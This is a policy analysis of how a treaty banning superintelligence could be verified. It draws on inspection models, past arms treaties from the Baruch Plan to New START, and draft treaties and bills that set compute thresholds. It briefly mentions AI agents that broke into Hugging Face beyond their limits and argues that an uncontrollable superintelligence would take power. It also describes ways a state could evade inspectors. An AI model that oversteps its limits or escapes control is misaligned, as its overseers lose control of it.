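Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect if the penalty is large compared with the prize. The military necessity objection amounts to a claim that G is enormous and P is close to zero, which would push the required chance of detection towards 100%. Shulman and Armstrong's point about sanctions concerns P. If a violator has already succeeded when inspectors catch it, the penalty may be worthless, so only detection before it succeeds should count towards d.

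The length of a secret project therefore matters a great deal. If each visit has an independent 10% chance of finding the project, n visits have a combined chance of

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Three visits are enough to reach 25%, and eleven to reach 67%. With monthly visits, inspectors would meet the 67% requirement against a project that took a year, but not against one that took six months. The same inspectors are more effective when breakout takes longer because they have time for more visits.

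The assumption of independence is optimistic, though. If the violator hides its chips at an undeclared site, a hundred visits to the declared sites will find nothing. A treaty would need either intelligence good enough to find the hidden site or *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice visits to any place another party suspects.

Deterrence depends on the potential violator's own estimates of the chance of being caught and the penalty that would follow. Inspectors who are very likely to detect a violation won't deter a government that thinks they are incompetent, and a penalty does little to deter if nobody expects to suffer it.

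Instead of a treaty, some strategists would rely on each power to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China would each have to observe the other's most advanced work to know when to intervene, and that both are prone to fail at this. Sabotage therefore depends on detection, as a treaty does, and detection would be harder without inspectors.

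### Why effective inspection can be unacceptable

States seldom agree to inspection, which is puzzling if inspection makes cheating unprofitable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of two states in a dispute, one of which may arm in secret while the other watches. In each round, the watching state either takes action that consumes resources, such as a war, limited strikes or an arms build-up of its own, or offers terms to settle the dispute. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds, the arming state becomes stronger and can demand better terms.

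Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests. A deal saves both sides the cost of weapons or war, and the watching state can use the saving to reward compliance. Spies and satellites may be enough to protect such a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspectors is possible only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

λ is the chance that one round of investment succeeds, and τ is the chance that spies or satellites detect it if it doesn't. S is the saving from the deal. W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the new weapons, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of the investment. δ is slightly below 1 because the future counts for a little less than the present. The left side is the reward the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

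Suppose that δ is 1, λ is 10%, S is 20 and k is 1. If the new weapons would improve the state's position by 50 (that is, W − V = 50), spies and satellites need an 11% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the improvement is 200, they need a 94% chance. If it is 250, even certain detection isn't enough, because the state might succeed before anyone could react. The simpler inspection condition leaves out this possibility, which is the most worrying one for superintelligence because a single success could be decisive.

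When spies and satellites miss too much, a deal requires the arming state to give the other side access. Coe and Vaynman say that monitoring must then reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the watching state gains a large military advantage. Inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons, for example, also learn how to attack it. If any access sufficient to catch cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

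Coe and Vaynman give Iraq after the Gulf War as one example. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. A state with nothing to hide can therefore obstruct inspectors just as a guilty one would. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the rivalries between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

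### Data centres with civilian and military users

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in the RAND collection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and because AI is so deeply embedded, they would see other secrets too. An inspector who examined an AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might learn about weapons, intelligence work and trade secrets at once, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, are fundamentally flawed.

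Lamberth and Scharre's argument is stronger against a limit on military AI than against a ban on superintelligence. To enforce a limit on military AI, inspectors would have to tell a program that plans deliveries from one that plans air strikes. A ban on superintelligence would cover both civilian and military projects, so inspectors would only need to know whether a training run was too large or too capable, whatever its purpose. Lamberth and Scharre mention restrictions on computing hardware as one possible basis for verification, and inspecting hardware reveals less than inspecting software.

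Inspections could still expose military secrets, because one data centre might train a medical model, run a bank's customer service and analyse satellite pictures for the armed forces. Even a count of its chips would reveal something about the country's military capacity, and records of each job would reveal more. The data centre's location and power supply would interest anyone planning an attack.

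The next table uses invented figures to show how these difficulties interact. In this example, the ban is worth 8 to the state that admits the inspectors.

| What inspectors may see | Chance of catching a violation | Security cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power lines, from satellites | 10% | 0 |
| The number of chips and the size of each job | 40% | 3 |
| All code, data and results | 80% | 15 |

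The state would accept the first two levels of access and refuse the third. If it gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching it to deter cheating, and counting chips is enough. If it loses only 5, they need a 67% chance, which only the third level provides. Heavier penalties can therefore replace more intrusive inspection, as can technology that catches more violations while revealing less.

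Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for instance by running it on its own hardware and isolated networks. Inspectors could then work freely in civilian data centres without seeing military secrets, which could help a ban. But military centres would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden project, and a treaty that exempted them would not cover the projects that rivals fear most.

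Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that every problem in verifying limits on advanced AI has a technical solution. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would require less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. It would also mean building advanced AI, which a ban is supposed to prevent.

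### When information makes a race more dangerous

Inspection also reveals how far each side has got, which can make a race more dangerous. Shulman and Armstrong outlined a model in which the risk of an accident depends on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development times, how much speed a competitor gains by accepting more risk, and how strongly each one prefers that somebody builds AI safely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's progress.

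Suppose full safety precautions would delay a team by six months. A team that knows it is one month behind can overtake the leader by dropping its precautions. The leader knows this too, so it can take only one month's worth of precautions without risking its lead. If neither team knew how far along the other was, neither could tell how much caution would lose it the race, and both might take more precautions.

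Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in the RAND collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of their rivals' abilities and intentions and may miscalculate. In her view, a faster, more transparent race could be more stable because everyone would share the same expectations.

One argument concerns careless development and the other concerns conflict between states, so both could be right. Neither is a strong objection to inspections while states are keeping the ban, because there is then no race to speed up. But if the ban is failing, news that a rival is a few months from success could persuade a government to abandon its own precautions or to launch the first strike that Miller feared.

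Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a state is complying, not how good its scientists or algorithms are. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Shulman suggested using machines that could examine everything but report only violations. This would also ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. But both governments would have to trust the machines, and each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

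### Whether uncontrollable AI has any military value

Supporters of a ban answer the military necessity objection by pointing out that an army wants weapons that follow its orders. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it will not serve the country that builds it, and winning the race achieves nothing. Aguirre's prediction that AGI would take power instead of granting it leads to the same conclusion. On this argument, G in the inspection condition is negative, so a well-informed state would not cheat even if nobody was watching.

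As logic this is sound, but it depends on leaders accepting the premise. Using the earlier figures, with a prize of 10 and a disaster that costs 100, the gain from undetected cheating is

G = 10 × (1 − x) − 100 × x = 10 − 110x

where x is the chance of disaster that the leader believes in.

| Chance of disaster the leader believes in | Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed if the loss is 30 | Detection needed if the loss is 5 |
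|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 25% | 67% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 13% | 47% |
| 10% | −1 | None | None |

A leader who accepts the 10% median risk from the survey of AI researchers has no reason to cheat. One who puts the risk at 5% has a reason, but weaker inspection would be enough to deter him. One who dismisses the danger is as tempted to cheat as he would be if AI were perfectly safe. The results also depend on how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be compared with defeat. A ruler who expects to be killed if he is defeated may think the two are about equally bad.

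There are several reasons to expect doubters. Mueller notes that AI companies and their promoters have strong incentives to talk up AGI's power because this attracts investment, and that governments have a much smaller voice. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. Shulman and Armstrong add that the governments with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk are the most likely to take the lead. History offers little guidance on whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely improbable, so their leaders never had to make that choice.

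Control is also a matter of degree. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exceeded their limits, but an intelligence service might still want systems that break into computers so effectively. A government could accept that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable and still want the most powerful AI short of it, hoping to stop in time. The reply therefore supports a ban on superintelligence alone better than one that also covers AGI. Under the broader ban, states would have to give up systems that might be useful in war, so it would need stronger inspection.

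Persuading leaders of the danger and inspecting their data centres therefore partly substitute for each other. Persuasion is cheaper and reveals no secrets, but a government can't easily verify what a rival's leader believes, and the next leader may believe something else. It would be safer to inspect enough to deter a leader who thinks superintelligence would obey him.

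## What past arms treaties and their inspections achieved

Some arms treaties have had intrusive inspections, some have had weak ones and some have had none. Some treaties without inspectors have lasted for decades, and some states have cheated while inspectors were in the country. Inspections have mattered most when a state could break a treaty secretly, and they have worked badly when inspectors could visit only sites the state had declared.

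| Agreement | What it banned or limited | Who could inspect | How well states kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National atomic weapons and dangerous nuclear work | An international authority, which would also have run the plants | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Nobody; states watched from outside | Members largely kept it and tested underground instead |
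| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspectors at declared sites, with wider access in many countries after 1997 | Most members kept it; Iraq and Libya cheated, and North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and keeping biological weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side's inspectors, until 2001 | Both sides destroyed their missiles; Russia later tested a banned one |
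| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | International inspectors at declared sites, and anywhere on request | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Syria kept using chemical weapons |
| New START, 2010 | More than 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on each side | Each side's inspectors, 18 times a year | Both sides broadly kept the limits; Russia ended inspections before the treaty expired |

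### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal studied how to stop other countries from building them, and concluded that inspectors alone could not do it. The same mines and enrichment plants could supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended. The group proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any government with its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

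Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while its rival was still armed, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before it could check anything. That December, a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

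The failure supports the military necessity objection, though it is hard to know whether better terms would have helped much, since Stalin's bomb project was already under way. Negotiating a ban on superintelligence would be easier in one respect, because no state would have to surrender an existing weapon. But the country with the most chips and the best models would still have more to give up, and both sides would again argue about who should go first.

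### Three inspections or seven

Talks on banning nuclear tests opened in Geneva in 1958. Explosions in the air scatter radioactive dust, which other countries can detect from far away. Underground explosions were harder to identify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, explains that instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven.

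Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, and that neither came from a scientist. An invented example shows how much the difference might have mattered. Suppose earthquakes cause 70 suspicious tremors a year, a cheating state adds ten secret tests, and inspectors pick tremors to investigate at random. Seven inspections then have a 62% chance of catching at least one test, and three have a 33% chance. By the inspection condition, three would deter a state that stood to lose at least twice as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating. Seven would be enough even if the loss were only about 60% of the gain. But if the state risked only a single test, seven inspections would have about a 10% chance of catching it and three about 4%, so neither number would offer much assurance.

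The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, the only kind that required inspectors. Members have largely kept it, although some underground explosions leaked radioactivity across borders. France and China didn't join, and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. A ban on AI that covered only sites visible to satellites might similarly move the work to hidden ones.

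The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear tests and provides for on-site inspections, but it has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a ban, much of that time before governments were ready to negotiate. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but warns that there will not be twenty years to do it for AI.

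### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which followed the American renunciation that Joy admired, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government was building a new generation of biological weapons even as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Lamberth and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The secret programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and it continued into the 1990s. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet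 officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers the strongest support of any treaty for the claim that great powers will cheat if nobody can check. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, inspections in the United States might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme, as the assurance game would predict. But leaders who wanted the weapons for their own sake would have carried on.

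Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories. They visited civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military ones. Members of the convention then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose commercial secrets and American biodefence research.

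Daley also mentions disputes over export controls, but thinks the technology itself made the politics harder. He borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large AI data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment.

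### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has much stronger provisions. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared stockpiles and chemical plants. CNAS reports that by 2022 they had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks. The United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. The inspectors' task might have been harder with a more useful weapon, but armies had already found that gas rarely wins battles.

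The convention also allows challenge inspections anywhere in a member's territory. The organisation's executive council can stop one only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can cover equipment and lock away papers unrelated to chemical weapons. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and they can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime.

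No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also request an inspection in return. Syria is evidence against the argument that the threat of an inspection is enough to deter cheating. It joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its government went on using chemical weapons against its own people. Other members had ample grounds to suspect Syria, but relied on special investigations instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

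Supporters of an AI ban who want challenge inspections should therefore worry about whether anyone would use them. Random visits to a few sites a year would not imply that anyone had broken the ban. The 108-hour delay would also give a company time to erase the records of a training run, though it could hardly remove tens of thousands of chips while inspectors watched the gates.

### Counting missiles

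Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, including those with conventional warheads. A ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have affected fewer weapons, but CNAS points out that it would have been harder to verify. Inspectors can recognise a missile from the outside far more easily than they can tell what kind of warhead it carries.

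By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later. Each also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. This was remarkable access for enemies to grant, but it had limits. The United States had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. When the Soviet government began to accept intrusive inspection, American officials became reluctant to let Soviet inspectors into their own sensitive plants, and the two sides settled for access to listed sites.

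The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001. Russia later tested a banned missile. American intelligence detected the violation without inspectors, and the United States formally accused Russia in 2014. Five years of complaints failed to bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The order of events suggests that inspections had been restraining Russia, but they covered only listed sites and might well have missed the new missile. Both governments also had less reason to keep the treaty by then, because China had never joined and could build as many such missiles as it liked.

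New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. This let them check the number without seeing much else, as Coe and Vaynman recommend. The two countries made 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The United States never accused Russia of greatly exceeding the limits, so the inspections ended because of a dispute unrelated to the limits. A dispute like that could also end inspections under an AI ban.

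### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s they mostly checked material that governments had declared.

Iraq passed inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors went to the buildings there that held declared material and had no routine right to enter the others. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council empowered inspectors to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a programme that had cost billions of dollars. One of Iraq's methods used huge magnets to separate uranium, which the United States had done in the Second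 World War and abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts had been looking for it. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if they watched only for the training methods that leading companies currently prefer.

In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours', and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary. Libya and Syria had not accepted it when they pursued their secret nuclear projects, and foreign intelligence services discovered both. Iran applied it for two periods and stopped each time. The agency also has an older power to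 demand special inspections at undeclared sites, which it used in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It left in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

Despite these cases, CNAS calls the treaty a tremendous success, because many people in the 1960s expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades and there are now nine. Inspectors deserve part of the credit, but American promises to defend allies and the cost and difficulty of making bombs also reduced demand for them. Cost and difficulty would not be reliable barriers to building banned AI if better algorithms kept making powerful systems cheaper.

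### Which bans held

A CNAS study of cases from ancient India onwards attributes the success of arms control to two factors. The first is the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness. The second is feasibility, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether states can see one another obeying it, and how many states have to take part.

In 1899 European governments banned shells and other projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas. Their government argued that this was legal because they had used no projectiles. Germany had feared that France would be first with gas weapons, possibly in part because American newspapers had mistakenly reported a French gas shell. Both sides were soon using gas shells despite the ban. In the Second World War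 all the major powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle. CNAS attributes the difference mainly to experience. In 1915 nobody knew what gas could do, but by 1939 governments knew that it would bring retaliation without deciding the war.

Governments considering a ban on superintelligence resemble those of 1915, when poison gas was new, more than those of 1939, which had already seen it used in war. Today's governments don't know how useful the technology would be, and they may act on exaggerated reports of a rival's progress. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany released chlorine from canisters in 1915 and argued that this was legal. An AI treaty that limited only single training runs could leave a similar loophole, because a company could combine several smaller runs.

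Simple bans have usually done better in war than rules about use. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" needs no interpretation, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when. Britain and Germany began the Second World War trying to bomb only military targets. That restraint ended after German crews who had lost their way bombed central London in August 1940, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Rules for submarines failed because crews could not safely follow them. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine was supposed to surface, warn the ship and look after the ship's crew, which made the submarine an easy target if the ship was armed.

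A ban on superintelligence would be harder to apply than a ban on gas, which soldiers can recognise. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that a ban on AI in general could be clear enough, because people use the term so loosely. A limit on chips or computing would be clearer but less directly related to the danger. For new weapons, Lamberth and Scharre also favour rules about purpose over rules about technical details, because details go out of date. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, specifies the laser's purpose rather than its power. For AI, this advice conflicts with the need for verification, because inspectors can measure computing but not purpose.

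Formal inspection matters less in this analysis than one might expect. Neither the 1899 ban on expanding bullets nor the treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed has inspectors. In the seabed talks, the Soviet Union wanted every installation open to inspection. The United States objected, partly because this would have exposed its non-nuclear equipment, and argued that nobody could hide a nuclear base there anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers but had no provision for checking compliance, perhaps because nobody can build a battleship unnoticed. It and its successors lasted 14 years and ended after Japan, which had resented its smaller quota from the start, walked out. The legal form of an agreement also seems to matter little, according to CNAS. States have obeyed informal understandings and broken binding treaties, depending on whether they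 feared retaliation in kind.

The analysis explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, partly because people judge the horribleness of the same weapon differently in different settings. Police forces use expanding bullets because they stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander, yet armies treat them as too cruel for war. For a ban on superintelligence, the small number of countries with enough chips would count in its favour and the possible military value would count heavily against it, but the analysis gives no way to tell which matters more.

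### Japan's guns and China's ships

McKibben's best examples of restraint involved no treaty. Japanese armies used tens of thousands of guns in the 1590s. After Tokugawa Ieyasu unified the country in 1603, his government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, Nagahama, and required government permission for every order. From 1609 it paid them a salary whether or not they made guns. Production fell to a few dozen large guns one year and 250 to 300 small ones the next, in a country with half a million samurai. CNAS considers this one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever, although Japan never formally outlawed guns.

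Japan's method of restricting guns is relevant to AI. The government controlled the few gunsmiths and compensated them for lost business, and advanced chips can likewise be made in only a few factories. But Japan could safely neglect guns because it was at peace, was surrounded by sea and had weak neighbours. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but reversed the policy in 1543, when he went to war with France. Restraint in Japan ended after American warships arrived in 1853, when Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old.

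China's withdrawal from the sea was less complete. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, then stopped, largely because the voyages were expensive and the northern frontier was under threat. The government also restricted private trade overseas, but smugglers evaded the rules so widely that officials relaxed them in 1567. Like Japan, China faced no strong naval rival when it gave up its fleet. When Britain attacked in the Opium War of 1839, China's navy was far too weak to stop it.

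Sotala and Yampolskiy object that neither country's restraint lasted. This reply to McKibben is too quick, because a ban on superintelligence that lasted as long as Japan's neglect of guns would give researchers 250 years to learn how to control one. The better objection is that each country decided alone, without a serious competitor. The United States and China compete with each other, so neither can copy Tokugawa Japan unless the other does too.

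### How the arguments over test bans could return

Daley draws three warnings from this history. The first is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, that whatever reassures one side may expose the other. The second is that methods that improve monitoring also improve spying. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in records of chip use might also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The third is that a state handing over records has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from them.

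Lastly, Daley warns of a dispute over the standard of proof. He expects opponents of an AI ban to cite every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it, as happened in the debates over a nuclear test ban. Scientists had found that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would produce a much weaker tremor. Digging such a cavity in secret would have been difficult, and the work might have been detected. Supporters of the test ban stressed these difficulties, while opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating made the treaty unacceptable.

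He thinks these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This leaves the other side less certain, and its domestic critics demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Much as Shulman did, he proposes three ways to slow this cycle. The monitoring system would reveal only whether a state is complying. The inspected state could check what the system collected. A panel both sides trust would test claims about evasion before anyone uses them to demand more access. He also wants violations detected during a training run, before anyone can copy the model.

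The missile treaties are some evidence that governments can escape this spiral. The INF negotiators settled for inspections of listed sites, and New START let each side cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Those deals were easier because both sides already had enough missiles to destroy each other, so a small violation changed little. Daley acknowledges that a race for a lasting monopoly in AI may lack this basis for restraint. The agreement he has in mind would also only require states to declare and monitor large training runs. A ban would require more trust, because states would have to give those runs up.

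### What the cases can't show

Seven agreements are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. Governments mostly sign treaties that they expect to keep, or that they think they could survive others breaking. The good record of inspected treaties may therefore be due as much to what the treaties covered as to the inspections. The record also omits any undetected cheating. Someone judging the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978, the year before the anthrax leak, might well have called it a success.

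The Soviet biological programme, Iraq's enrichment and Russia's missile all came to light before they gave anyone a decisive advantage, and other countries still had time to respond with sanctions, force or weapons of their own. If a secret superintelligence brought such an advantage, a rate of cheating that was tolerable under past treaties would be too high.

None of the treaties restricted a general-purpose technology. Governments banned gas shells without banning chemistry, and CNAS compares a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It argues that countries are competing over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, skilled people and energy, which arms control was never designed to handle. This criticism applies less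 to a ban on training superintelligence, which would target one product of the technology, as the ban on gas shells did. But the largest training runs are the main business of some of the world's richest companies, whereas gas shells were a sideline for the chemical industry.

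## What the draft treaties and bills would prohibit

The draft treaties and bills would prohibit the steps that lead towards superintelligence, mainly very large training runs, but they differ on how early a developer would have to stop. They target these steps because officials would have to recognise a superintelligence before its developer finished building it and, unlike the inspectors who counted missiles, nobody knows what they would be looking for.

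Two of the most detailed texts are draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is shorter, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published it on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The third text is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026.

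### Defining something that doesn't exist yet

Both treaties define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No evaluator could safely test whether a system meets this definition, so the treaties presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence. Nobody has to prove that the system would have been dangerous.

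Scher and colleagues use the amount of computation as a proxy for what a system can do because officials can define and measure it. They would prefer to limit a system's abilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training a new AI.

The American bill relies more on describing what a system can do, and its sponsors changed that description within weeks. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this would ban AGI, and perhaps some models already on sale. The bill as introduced covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar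 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That threshold is closer to superintelligence, though still lower than outperforming people at essentially everything.

Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. But the summaries give no method for measuring any of this. Current models are much better at some tasks than others, so a company whose model beat experts at mathematics but failed at routine office work could argue for years about what counts as a domain. A court might not settle the argument until after the company had built the system.

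### Where the limits on computation lie

The bill's other restriction is easier to apply. It freezes advanced AI development at 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department has written safety rules. The sponsors' summaries describe the freeze but leave out the number.

Other proposals set different thresholds. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill about testing rather than prohibition, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Aguirre, who wants AI tools without AGI, suggests a cap of 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long each amount of training would take on 25,000 H100 chips, assuming the same rate used earlier for a frontier model, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

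| Training operations | Proposal | What applies above the limit | Time on 25,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | A ban on further training of a finished model | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | A ban on training | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A freeze until safety rules exist | 12 days |
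| 10²⁶ | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal oversight | 116 days |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | A ban on training | 3.2 years |

The If Anyone Builds It treaty uses the same three limits as Scher and colleagues. The strictest limit on training compute is one-thousandth of Aguirre's. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 90 times the compute allowed by the treaty and nine times that allowed by the Sanders bill, but it would fall within Aguirre's cap.

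Scher and colleagues chose a low figure on purpose. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. Their agreement would therefore roll back the training of new models rather than hold it at its present level, much as the Washington Naval Treaty made navies scrap ships they already had. People could still use the old models. A ban on using them would be hopeless to enforce because many can be freely downloaded, but the limit of 10²³ would stop anyone from improving them much.

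The margin is necessary because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match the trillion-parameter model after about four years without breaking the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

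Under both treaties, the head of the technical staff can change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council of governments approves it. The Risk Evaluation Act is slower because the responsible secretary must submit any new definition to Congress before it can take effect.

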